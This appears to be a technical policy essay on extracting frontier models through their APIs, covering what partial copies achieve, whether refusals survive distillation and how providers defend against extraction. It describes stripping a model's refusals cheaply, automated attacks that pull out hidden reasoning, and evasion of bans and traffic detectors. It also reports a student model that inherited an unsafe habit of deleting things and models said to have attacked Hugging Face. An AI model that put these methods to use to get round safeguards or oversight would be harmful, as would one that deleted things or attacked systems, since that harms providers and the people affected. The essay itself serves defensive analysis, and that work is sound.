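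## What a partial copy is good for

Nobody outside the accused labs knows how much extraction helped them overall. It is easier to work out how good a student model has to be for a particular job. A student that solves one hard problem in twenty is useless to a paying customer, but it may be good enough for a lab to start a round of reinforcement learning.

### A cheap substitute for one task

Many companies send a frontier model the same kind of request thousands of times a day, for example to sort invoices or find a clause in a contract. A student can take over such a job without matching its teacher, as long as its lower price makes up for its extra mistakes. Suppose the teacher answers correctly with probability q at a cost of $c_T$, the student with probability p at a cost of $c_S$, and each mistake costs E to put right. The student is cheaper overall if

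$$(q-p)\,E < c_T - c_S$$

In an invented example, the teacher's answer costs 16 cents, the price of 4,000 output tokens from Claude Fable 5.2, and the student's costs 0.1 cents. If each mistake wastes 50 cents of an employee's time, the student can be almost 32 percentage points less accurate than the teacher and still save money, but if each mistake costs $50, it can be only about 0.3 points less accurate.

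The student can be far worse than this if software can spot its mistakes, as when the totals on an invoice don't add up. The company can then send only the failed cases to the frontier model, and at these prices the student pays for itself even if it succeeds just 1% of the time. By the earlier estimate, 10,000 answers for training data cost $3,240. A student that handled every request itself would save that much in about 20,000 requests, though training and testing would add to the cost.

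*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) describes a substitute of this kind from CTGT, an AI company that markets to the finance industry. The substitute is GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with further training in financial reasoning. With answers limited to 8,000 tokens, it scored 83.6% on the FinanceReasoning test, compared with 81.9% for Kimi K3, and cost 1/160 as much per query. The limit may have lowered Kimi K3's score if that model normally reasons for longer.

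CTGT gave its model hints about its mistakes and trained it on its own corrected work, without needing a stronger teacher. A second version, trained on text from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, only matched the first. A better teacher might have added more, but for a routine business task, extraction may add little to what a company could achieve without it.

### A starting point for reinforcement learning

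As explained earlier, a student can learn from a hard problem through RL once it occasionally succeeds. To have an even chance of at least one success in k attempts, it needs a success rate of

$$p = 1 - 0.5^{1/k}$$

To have a 50% chance of solving a question at least once, a student model needs a success rate per attempt of 4.2% with 16 independent attempts, or 1.1% with 64. A lab can therefore make good use of a student that fails 19 out of 20 attempts at hard problems, if it can score the attempts reliably and has enough computing power to run them all.

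The benefit can spread to other models. CNAS points out that a lab can feed what a model learned in RL into the pretraining of its next model, which then starts out more capable. If the lab publishes a model's weights, other labs can distill from it without querying the original teacher. Some skill is probably lost at each step, but the later labs avoid the cost and risk of extraction.

### Entry into a field where a lab is weak

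A lab that is behind in a field needs a student that beats its own current model there. Suppose the lab's model scores 10 on a set of chemistry problems and the best rival scores 60. A student that scores 30 can write drafts for human experts to correct, though it is not ready for sale. The lab can also use it to find which problems are hard enough to be worth training on and to check whether its automatic scoring works.

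Extraction probably helps more here than it does for an ordinary business task, since the main alternative is to hire experts and wait for them to write examples. This effect is hard to find in public results, though. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, than on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Extraction might explain this, because programming skill may be easier to copy. But a lab with limited resources would also put programming first if that was what customers paid for.

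As mentioned earlier, someone can also use a partial copy as a stand-in for studying its teacher's weaknesses.

### Help with harmful work

A partial copy matters for harmful work if it gets someone past a step they could not manage otherwise. How good it has to be depends on the field. In hacking, a failed attempt is often only a small setback and the result is quickly clear, so a model that succeeds only occasionally may already help. In biology or chemistry, an unnoticed mistake can ruin weeks of work, so the model has to be more reliable or its user has to know enough to catch the errors.

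The most worrying claim, from Anthropic's September report, is that distilling a frontier model can help the student model gain dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects. Anthropic argues that nearly every task depends on general reasoning, so a student that learns to reason better about ordinary programming may also get better at things nobody asked the teacher about.

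This is plausible, but Anthropic published no data to support it. The report does not name the student, describe the tests, or give the size of the gain or the number of exchanges. "Little" could also be a lot in absolute terms. If one exchange in a thousand concerned biology, a campaign as large as Alibaba's would include 151,000 biology exchanges, far more than the thousand examples that greatly improved a capable student's mathematics. It is also unclear whether the student gained new knowledge or became better at using knowledge it already had. Anthropic has a good reason not to publish instructions for making a dangerous model, but it could give overall scores without revealing how to reproduce them.

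Some published evidence supports a related effect. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that open-weight models trained on a guarded model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap on hazardous chemistry tasks. As with the coding model in the first section, we can't tell from the share of the gap closed whether the models crossed a threshold that matters in practice.

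OpenAI made a narrower argument in November 2026. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, it said that the abilities to find software flaws and to help with biological research are useful to both defenders and attackers. A student that has copied only the skill may answer dangerous requests that its teacher might refuse. In OpenAI's comparison of traces and summaries, students that learned from full traces of programming and defensive security work became better at exploiting flaws, which fits this argument. But those traces were partly about security, so the experiment does not test Anthropic's stronger claim about exchanges that contain little about security.

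Zhipu's GLM-5.3 may be a real-world example. Anthropic says that Zhipu targeted the cyber skills of US models before releasing GLM-5.3, and 日本時事新聞 reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model more than twice as capable at writing attack code as its predecessor. But the improvement could also have come from Zhipu's own reinforcement learning, and no public comparison separates the two causes.

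The absolute score matters too, because a model that doubles a low score may still be unable to do much damage. When ExploitBench was new, the Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench* reported that publicly available models could exploit only a small fraction of known flaws. It also warned that frontier models might close this gap within months, so the estimate may soon be out of date.

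### Whether safeguards carry over

In February, Anthropic said distilled models were "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of the models they were distilled from. By September, it said these safeguards "do not transfer". The Frontier Model Forum says, more cautiously, that someone can copy a model's abilities without necessarily copying its safety measures.

A student model can inherit some of Claude's safeguards but not others. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate models that look for dangerous requests, and bans accounts that break its rules. These protections stay with Anthropic, so they don't carry over to a student. A student can learn the refusals that Anthropic trained into Claude if they appear in its training text, which is how the 2023 students of ChatGPT learned to decline some requests. But an extractor who wants a model that programs well has little reason to keep refusals and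 would probably filter them out as failed answers.

Anthropic's later post *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) makes the more defensible claim that companies have in practice released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities. This is a choice, because a lab can train its student model to refuse dangerous requests whatever the teacher's text contained.

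Such training offers limited protection once the weights are public. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* summarises a case in which an expert cut a model's refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5%. This took about ten hours and less than $500 of computing, and the model kept nearly all of its abilities. So whether an open-weight student inherited its teacher's refusals may matter little in the long run.

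### Censorship

A teacher model's unwanted habits might also carry over. Some American companies worry that a model trained on a Chinese model's text will pick up its political censorship. Yu and colleagues tested for this in the financial model they had trained on text from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

They wrote 152 pairs of questions. One question in each pair was sensitive in China, and the other asked the same kind of thing about another country. For example, they asked about the famine of the Great Leap Forward and also about the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. This separates a model that avoids all grim subjects from one that avoids only China's. Four models from different American companies then rated how censored each answer was, from 0 to 100. These are the average ratings for the 76 pairs on core political topics:

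| Model | Sensitive in China | Matched question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 71.2 | 25.8 | +45.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.8 | 15.3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B trained on its own corrected work | 15.5 | 15.2 | +0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B trained on DeepSeek's text | 14.1 | 15.5 | −1.4 |

The student shows no sign of the teacher's censorship. Across all 152 pairs, the teacher's gap was 32.0 points, while all three versions of GPT-OSS-120B had gaps between 2.6 and 3.9 points. Even the untrained version had such a gap, so it probably comes from imperfectly matched questions and not from DeepSeek. The teacher's overall gap implies a gap of about 19 points on the 76 pairs about economic events, such as a bank freeze in Henan province.

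CTGT sells AI models and has an interest in showing that its training methods are safe, but it published the questions, code and models, so others can check the result. The bigger limitation is that the student trained only on financial reasoning and never saw what DeepSeek writes about Tiananmen. The test therefore shows only that the student did not learn censorship from unrelated text. A student trained on the teacher's political answers would probably learn to censor. A lab can even train a model to do so on purpose. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write harmless replies to politically sensitive questions, probably so that DeepSeek's own models would learn to steer conversations away from them.

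### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In some experiments, a trait has passed from a teacher model to a student model through text unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning and found it when teacher and student shared a starting model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked about its favourite animal, this student often named the teacher's.

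This probably happens because the same weights affect outputs about both numbers and animals. An instruction to love wolves slightly changes which numbers the teacher is likely to output, and training a student to output those numbers may also make it more likely to favor wolves. In a model whose weights are unrelated to the teacher's, the numbers would have no such link to wolves.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. Like the compression study described earlier, they trained only a small set of added weights, using a method called LoRA. It leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and adds a correction:

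$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

A and B are narrow matrices, α sets the strength of the correction, and the rank r limits how many independent directions it can have. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving model, that share was 50.4% at rank 32, 1.0% at rank 2 and 22.0% at rank 256. The rank-32 figure fell to 12.9% when the experimenters left out the system prompt, a standing instruction that had come with every training example. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1.

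Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to matter much to someone who trains a Qwen model on Claude's answers, because the two presumably don't share a starting model. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B presumably don't either, so CTGT's result is unsurprising. The effect is a more realistic concern for a company that distills its own models.

Students can also pick up dangerous habits. Nexairi Mentis lists an April 2026 experiment by Dang and colleagues in which a teacher's unsafe habit of deleting things passed to its student. The student deleted things in 100% of cases, compared with 5% for the baseline.

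### What open-weight models already offer

For many purposes, capable open-weight models make extraction unnecessary. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes Nvidia's latest Nemotron models as largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. If distilling from open-weight models is enough for a company with Nvidia's resources, it is probably enough for a firm that wants to sort invoices. Extraction is also unnecessary for harmful uses, because a person who wants a model without safeguards can start from public weights.

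Extraction changes what someone can do only if it raises a model past the capability level the task requires. Open-weight models are probably already past that level for most routine work. Nobody has published a convincing estimate of the level required for the most serious biological and cyber harms, so we can't tell whether open-weight models are far below it or already past it, or how often extraction makes the difference.

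Extraction is most likely to help where closed models are clearly ahead of open ones and good examples are scarce, as in long programming tasks or a scientific field that only a few labs have worked on. It also helps when the teacher was trained on private data. For example, a company might have fine-tuned a model on twenty years of its own repair records, which no open-weight model would have been trained on.

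In other cases, extraction mainly saves time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, was 64 days behind the closed models when its weights came out. An extractor who copied a new closed model's skill immediately might therefore be only a few months ahead of someone who waited for open weights, though the lead could be much longer for a skill that open-weight developers neglect. A few months can decide whether a start-up wins a market, but they matter much less to a hospital that plans to use the same model for years.

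The open-weight alternative may itself depend on extraction. If Anthropic is right that Alibaba trained recent Qwen models on Claude's reasoning traces, someone who uses Qwen as a teacher gets some of Claude's skill second-hand. Each further extractor then gains less from extracting from Claude directly, because the free alternative is better. Extraction as a whole may still add a lot, since the free models might be weaker if no lab had extracted anything.

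## What changes for the companies that run the APIs

A company that sells access to a model can't hide everything of value in it, because customers are paying for its answers. The company should decide what to protect first, and how early to act, based on when extraction starts to cause damage.

### Full copies and yields

A threat model is a set of assumptions about who might attack a system, what they want and when the defender loses something. In the full-copy threat model, a provider loses little until somebody has a student that can replace the teacher. In the yield threat model, each batch of answers may make some student more useful, and the loss begins with the first batch that does.

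Dai and Dong define the extractor's advantage in a way that fits the yield model:

$$\text{advantage} = U(\text{student after } B \text{ queries}) - U(\text{student before})$$

Here B is the number of queries the extractor can make, and U measures performance on the tasks the extractor cares about. The extractor wins if the advantage exceeds a margin that depends on the task, so it can win even if its copy is far from complete.

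The two models disagree most about a campaign that the provider cuts short. The OpenThoughts student scored 31.2% before training. If a ban had stopped the collection early, the earlier rough rule of 12 points for every tenfold increase in examples gives these estimates:

| Answers collected before the ban | Estimated score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 63.3% | 100% |
| 600,000 | 59.7% | 89% |
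| 120,000 | 51.3% | 63% |

By this estimate, an extractor whose campaign is stopped halfway keeps 89% of the gain, although under the full-copy model the provider has succeeded. The 12 points are probably too high, in which case a late ban would take away even less of the gain.

An extractor also keeps any answers it saved before a ban. Just Security, a website on law and national security, notes that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, and that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. If each account had received 50 answers before its ban, the network would have collected a million. Bans are still useful because they cut an extractor off from the next model and from new judgements for a grader.

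Even a small number of extracted responses can be useful. A thousand well-chosen traces greatly improved a capable student model's mathematics, and 600 queries were enough for a rough copy of GPT-5.4's judgement. In OpenAI's July case, 日本時事新聞 reports that more than 4,000 users sent the 16,000 requests of 24 and 25 July, about four each. OpenAI counts these as attempts, not successes, but if one in sixteen had worked, the operators would have had a thousand traces after two days.

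The yield model also changes which skills a provider should guard first. Suppose open-weight models score 88 at summarising documents and the provider's model scores 90, while on long programming tasks the scores are 30 and 70. Summaries can give an extractor only about two points that it couldn't get for free, but programming sessions might give it twenty. CNAS points out that an extractor can target a skill through its choice and volume of prompts, and Anthropic says the February campaigns targeted the skills that most set Claude apart. A provider should therefore probably guard long programming tasks and dangerous technical skills first, and also guard the model's work as a grader and task writer, while general conversation can come last.

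Providers also need to consider people who never open an account. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", that pass requests on to US models. Every prompt and answer passes through the proxy, so its owner could keep the transcripts and sell them as training data. The buyer would get the same data as if it had sent the queries itself, while the provider would see only ordinary people asking ordinary questions. The 2023 imitators of ChatGPT had already shown that this can work by training on conversations they found on the web.

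Open-weight students spread the loss further, because anyone can use them as teachers and the provider has no account to close.

### Who extracts, and with what

The budgets and harvests in this table are rough guesses, based on the prices and experiments described earlier.

| Extractor | Budget for queries | Starting model | Goal | Harvest that could already help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival lab | Hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars | Its own model, close to the frontier | Better coding and agents, a start for RL, a grader | Hundreds of judgements, thousands of hard traces |
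| Small team | Hundreds to thousands of dollars | An open-weight model with a few billion weights | A cheap substitute for one task | 1,000 to 10,000 answers |
| Criminal group | Small, or someone else's money | An open-weight model without refusals | Help with fraud or hacking | Whatever gets it past one step it can't manage |

A rival lab gains the most from each answer because it can train the student model with extensive RL afterwards. It may also pay less than the list price, since the three agencies say Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers.

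Small teams no longer need special skills or much hardware to distill a model through its API. In *Distillation without the dark*, Baseten, which sells tools for training and running models, repeated Microsoft's adversarial method, GAD, with GPT-5.2 as the teacher and a student of 4 billion weights. It used eight graphics processors, which fit in a single server. Most such teams are harmless, though they may break a provider's terms.

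Criminals usually find it easier to use the original model than to extract a copy. Anthropic describes how suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms, took a victim's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key costs the thief nothing and gives access to the full model. Extraction would become more attractive to such groups if providers got better at shutting them out, because providers can't revoke access to a copy that a group runs itself.

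### Hiding probabilities and reasoning

Most providers have stopped returning logits or log-probabilities. This protects the last layer but does little to protect skills. In the BERT experiments, students trained without probabilities did only slightly worse than students trained with them. Those students did not go through RL afterwards, which would probably have made the difference even less important. Honest customers lose a way to measure the model's confidence and to notice when a provider has quietly swapped models.

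Providers put more effort into hiding reasoning. OpenAI trains its models to recognise and refuse requests for their reasoning, while separate classifiers check the customer's input and the model's output. The output check also covers the values that a model passes to outside tools. In GPT-6.2, the API ties hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards later reasoning if someone changes an earlier message. OpenAI published the results of an internal test in November, in which automated attackers adapted to the model's replies. The table gives their average rates of success:

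| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning behind an earlier answer | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning about the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

This is a large improvement, but both the model and the safeguards changed, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed. The attackers were six AI models with only the information an outside customer would have, and a person with a new idea might do better.

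The safeguards make traces more expensive to collect. If each attempt succeeded independently at the rates in the table, a thousand traces would take about 1,850 attempts without the safeguards (54.0% success) and about 111,000 with them (0.9%). With a 500-token prompt and 8,000 tokens of output per attempt, the cost rises from about $600 to $36,000. A rival lab could still afford this, but 110,000 failed attempts would give the provider many chances to notice. According to Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026), OpenAI already acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

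The safeguards sometimes block honest customers too. OpenAI's November document gives no rate for this. Anthropic puts the rate for its own classifiers below 0.1%, as 日本時事新聞 reports, and still charges for blocked requests. Even so low a rate can add up for an agent. If each request has a 0.1% chance of a false block, the chance of at least one in a task with 50 requests is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{50} = 4.9\%$$

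Developers also have to change how their programs work. Many developers shorten long conversations by replacing old messages with a summary or trimming tool output. In OpenAI's newer models, such an edit discards the reasoning that came after the edited part, so the model has to redo it, which costs more, takes longer and may make the answer worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to the history without rewriting it, and offers its own compression function that keeps the later reasoning.

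The most serious drawback of hiding reasoning traces may be that customers can't see their agents' reasoning. O'Shei (2026) argues in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them, because a trace is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. A customer who sees it early can stop the agent before it deletes something. The provider still has the full trace and could watch it on the customer's behalf, but doesn't always know what the customer wanted the agent to do. Summaries of the trace help somewhat, and they also benefit customers by preventing models from leaking memorised passwords and API keys, according to a report cited by Javaheri and colleagues.

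Two groups have tested summaries on students that later received RL, and they got the conflicting results described earlier for cyber tasks and mathematics. Javaheri and colleagues also give a general reason to doubt that summaries can protect a skill. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs all its steps, and so does an extractor training a student on proofs. A provider that removed steps from each answer would hurt both, and customers would move to a competitor whose model was easier to use.

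### Making the text worse to learn from

A provider could also show the model's reasoning but choose the words so that they make poor training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this one token at a time.

The provider doesn't know which student an extractor will train, so it uses a stand-in, the proxy student, with weights $\theta_P$. Let $\ell(\theta_P)$ be the proxy's loss on a skill the provider wants to protect. If the proxy took one small training step of size η on a token v, after the text x so far, its loss would change by about

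$$\eta\,\big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta_P),\; \nabla \log p(v \mid x;\theta_P)\big\rangle$$

The brackets denote an inner product, which is positive if learning the token makes the proxy worse at the skill. Calculating this separately for 100,000 possible tokens would be far too slow. But the inner product is also the rate at which the token's log-probability changes when the proxy's weights move in the direction $g = \nabla \ell(\theta_P)$. The provider can therefore compute g once, make a second copy of the proxy whose weights have moved a tiny distance ε in that direction, and compare the two copies:

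$$\hat\Delta(v \mid x) = \frac{\log p(v \mid x;\theta_P+\varepsilon g)-\log p(v \mid x;\theta_P)}{\varepsilon}$$

The second copy is slightly worse at the protected skill, and the formula picks out the tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the original does. One pass through each copy covers the whole vocabulary. The teacher, with weights $\theta_T$, then samples its next token with a probability proportional to

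$$\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p(v \mid x;\theta_T)+\lambda\,\hat\Delta(v \mid x)\Big)$$

The temperature τ controls how random the choice is, and λ sets the strength of the protection. With λ = 0, the teacher writes normally. In an invented example with τ = 1, the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60% and "thus" 40%, and the term $\lambda\hat\Delta$ is 0 for "so" and 0.5 for "thus". The protection changes the probabilities to 48% and 52%. A reader wouldn't notice this change, but a long trace contains thousands of such choices.

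Savani and colleagues tested the method on school and competition mathematics, with a 7-billion-weight teacher and a student from a different model family than the proxy. They could push the student's score below its level before distillation while the teacher still got 70% of the problems right. Making the teacher's choices more random did the same only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. In a talk also titled *Antidistillation Sampling*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker described a milder setting in which the teacher was 80% accurate and the student's accuracy fell from 62% to about 45%.

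Customers would notice the stranger choices. In the talk's examples, the reasoning was mostly normal, but it included fragments of computer code in a problem about schoolchildren's money. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found traces that switched to another language on English questions, though the final answers stayed correct. A customer who reads the trace to check the work would see this damage, even though a test of only the teacher's final answers would miss it.

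The method has done poorly in later tests. In the experiment by Javaheri and colleagues described earlier, its weaker settings lost nearly all their effect after RL, even though they had cut the teacher's performance by 10% and 30%. The student had only half a billion weights, so the numbers may not carry over to a frontier lab. Still, Javaheri and colleagues think even the 10% loss is probably too much for a provider to accept, and few companies would disagree after years of competing for a point or two on benchmarks.

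*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) also found, without any RL, that students that adapted to the defence recovered much more capability than earlier tests had suggested. Under this tougher test, compute-heavy defences lost much of their apparent advantage over a simple one, which combines the teacher's predictions with a proxy student's and leaves the reasoning more readable.

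It may be better to leave the teacher unchanged and rewrite its reasoning traces afterwards, which doesn't affect its ability to answer correctly. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) takes this approach and reports that it works against students with up to 32 billion weights, which is much closer to a realistic size. But Javaheri and colleagues found no earlier study of distillation defences that trained its students with RL after distillation, so nobody can assume the protection would survive RL.

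### True answers that teach nothing useful

Dai and Dong's "Knowledge Trap" is designed to waste the extractor's queries. It plants true but useless facts from the medical topics mentioned earlier, such as humoral pathology, and from similar collections for other fields.

The 1,500 topics for medicine form a network in which each leads to three others. The system scores each query for suspicion based on its length, words such as "explain" and how long the session has lasted. Once the score is high enough, the system adds a sentence mentioning one of the planted topics to its normal answer. An extractor whose program picks its next questions from earlier answers may follow the hint. The reply then contains more hints, and these unfamiliar topics look worth asking about because the student model is uncertain about them.

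The tests used GPT-4.1 as the teacher and an 8-billion-weight Llama model as the student, with 100 to 2,000 queries on medicine, finance and law. The trap reduced the student's agreement with the teacher by 6.2% on average, and honest users' accuracy did not fall. The effect is modest, and the method is weaker against extractors that don't build new questions from old answers. The tests measured agreement after fine-tuning, without RL. RL could not easily supply missing medical facts, so the loss might last longer in medicine than in mathematics, but that would need testing.

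The system can harm honest customers even if the accuracy score doesn't change. It could flag a hospital whose staff ask long medical questions all day. The hospital's doctors would then find remarks about ancient theories of disease at the end of correct answers. The doctors would probably ignore the remarks, but they might wonder what else was wrong with the product.

### Watching traffic instead of single queries

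A single question about tax law looks the same whether it comes from a lawyer or from someone extracting the model, but ten thousand questions that cover tax law evenly, with no follow-ups, look less like a lawyer's work. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) therefore compare windows of 1,500 queries with a provider's normal traffic in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*.

A small language model first turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings end up close together. A function k then gives the similarity of two queries. The detector compares a normal batch X with a new batch Y by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

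$$\text{MMD}^2(X,Y) = \overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

The bars stand for averages over pairs of different queries. If the average similarity is 0.30 among normal queries, 0.50 among new queries, and 0.25 between the two batches, the result is 0.30 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.30. If both batches came from the same kind of traffic, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing normal batches with each other, so it needs no examples of extraction.

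Liu and colleagues tested fourteen pairings of normal traffic with queries from published extraction methods. The table compares their detector with an older measure, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far queries lie from the centre of normal traffic. The numbers are the percentages of windows that set off an alarm:

| Extraction queries in the window | MMD | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
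| None (false alarms) | 0.3 | 14.2 |
| 5% | 59.0 | 70.5 |
| 10% | 93.7 | 83.2 |
| 25% | 100.0 | 91.9 |
| 100% | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The older method caught more of the windows with 5% extraction traffic, but it raised 47 times as many false alarms. Small amounts of extraction traffic are hard to detect because the squared distance shrinks with the square of the extractor's share. At 5%, it is one four-hundredth of its value for pure extraction traffic. Providers therefore have good reason to link related accounts and examine them together.

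Because most customers are honest, even a low false-alarm rate of 0.3% can make most alarms false. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 windows consist entirely of extraction traffic. The detector catches all 100 and also flags about 300 of the other 99,900, so three quarters of its alarms concern honest customers. This would be acceptable if an alarm only led an employee to take a closer look, but the alarms would be a poor basis for automatic bans.

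The test may also overstate the detector's accuracy. The 0.3% false-alarm rate represents only about six false alarms in about 2,100 normal windows, and those windows overlap because they draw on limited sets of questions. Real traffic also changes when a provider launches a product or students take exams. The extraction queries in the test came from research programs, such as one that explores medical topics, but some of the campaigns reported in September included requests from real customers, which would probably look much more like normal traffic.

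An extractor who asks all 59,029 questions that went into s1 fills 39 windows, which gives the provider a good chance of stopping the extraction early. But an extractor who has already picked the best thousand questions can finish before the first window is full. Providers can use smaller windows for the most valuable skills, but they should expect more errors because they will have fewer queries to compare.

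The detector doesn't change any answers, which is its main advantage for honest customers. But it reduces their privacy, since the provider has to store and analyse what they ask. A useful test of the detector would measure how good a student becomes, including after RL, when it learns only from the answers it gets before the alarm. Testing students after RL without that limit would make little sense, because the detector doesn't change the text they learn from.

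Javaheri and colleagues consider this kind of defence the most promising, but existing versions seem to detect campaigns mainly after the fact. Unlike changes to the text, it can also detect extractors who use the teacher as a grader and never train on its answers.

### Identity checks and restricted release

Bans work better if a new account is hard to get. A provider can ask for a company registration or an identity document before it allows heavy use, and it can check resellers too. Since 20 November, OpenAI has required approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models, but not for companies that build the models into a feature of their own app.

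OpenAI's new terms also forbid customers who are building a competing model from using OpenAI's models to write training data or tasks, grade or rank answers, or select data. The ban also covers people who do this work for someone else and train no model themselves, so it applies to sellers of transcripts. Terms don't stop anyone who lies about their identity, but they give the provider a clear reason to close an account.

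Identity checks delay new customers and require them to hand over documents that someone could steal. They are hardest on people without a registered company and people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as journalists in some countries. Large, honest companies will hardly notice them. A determined rival lab can hire someone to pass the check, so the checks mainly make it more expensive for the lab to replace each account it loses.

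A provider can restrict who gets answers that draw on a model's most sensitive skills. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that OpenAI decided on such limits because of hacking concerns. Models it was testing had carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face in July. The limits also reduce the number of people who can collect the model's answers on advanced cybersecurity, although extraction was not the stated reason for them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused cybersecurity queries, which reportedly defeated Zhipu's attempt to extract those skills.

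Withholding answers is probably the strongest defence for a narrow skill, because an extractor can't train on answers it never receives. But legitimate security researchers lose a good tool or have to apply for access. The protection is also incomplete, since students can gain some hazardous ability from harmless answers, as the chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues showed. No published test seems to compare students before and after RL when their teacher had restricted a skill, or when an identity check had limited the number of answers. Such a test would be worth running, because a student with good general reasoning might recover part of the missing skill through RL.

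### What the US government wants

The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI makes three recommendations to American AI companies:

1. Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks. Signs include new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, subscriptions that produce more traffic than one person could, and volumes typical of a large company.
2. Subtly alter the answers to suspected extractors, so that they gain less from the campaign.
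3. Share information between model providers, cloud platforms and API resellers, to expose campaigns that spread their requests over many services.

The advice on detection and sharing follows from the yield model, and OpenAI says it already shares signs of extraction with other providers. But sharing means companies exchange information about customers, some of whom will be innocent.

Altering answers is much riskier. In the example with 100,000 windows, three of every four customers who received altered answers would be honest, and nobody would tell them about the changes. A blocked customer can complain, but one who gets a subtly worse answer about a drug dose or a bridge may act on it. The mathematics experiments also suggest that mild alterations lose much of their effect after RL, so the provider would take this risk for little benefit. A company should at least have far better evidence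 than one traffic alarm before it alters answers.

The White House set out its position in an April 2026 memo, NSTM-4. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, Michael Kratsios wrote in the memo that foreign campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and extracted capabilities systematically. In Congress, H.R. 8283 is the House bill most closely tied to the subject. On 20 November, OpenAI was still calling for a law that would let the government identify and sanction foreign actors who extract capabilities, which suggests that no such law was yet in force. OpenAI also supports stronger controls on chip exports.

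A broad law could easily cover ordinary distillation. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert calls distillation an industry standard and the use of closed APIs for it a long-standing grey area. The Olmo models that Lambert helped build learned from a mix of open and closed models, and court proceedings between Elon Musk and OpenAI revealed that Musk's xAI had distilled from OpenAI's models. CNAS adds that OpenAI offers customers tools for distillation. A law that treated all training on another company's outputs as theft would apply to university researchers and many American start-ups, as well as the labs it was meant for.

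Lawmakers could instead target an extractor's methods, such as using false identities or stolen keys, or trying to obtain protected reasoning. Such a law would not affect most ordinary distillation, but it also would not cover an extractor who pays for an account under its real name and asks a thousand well-chosen questions.
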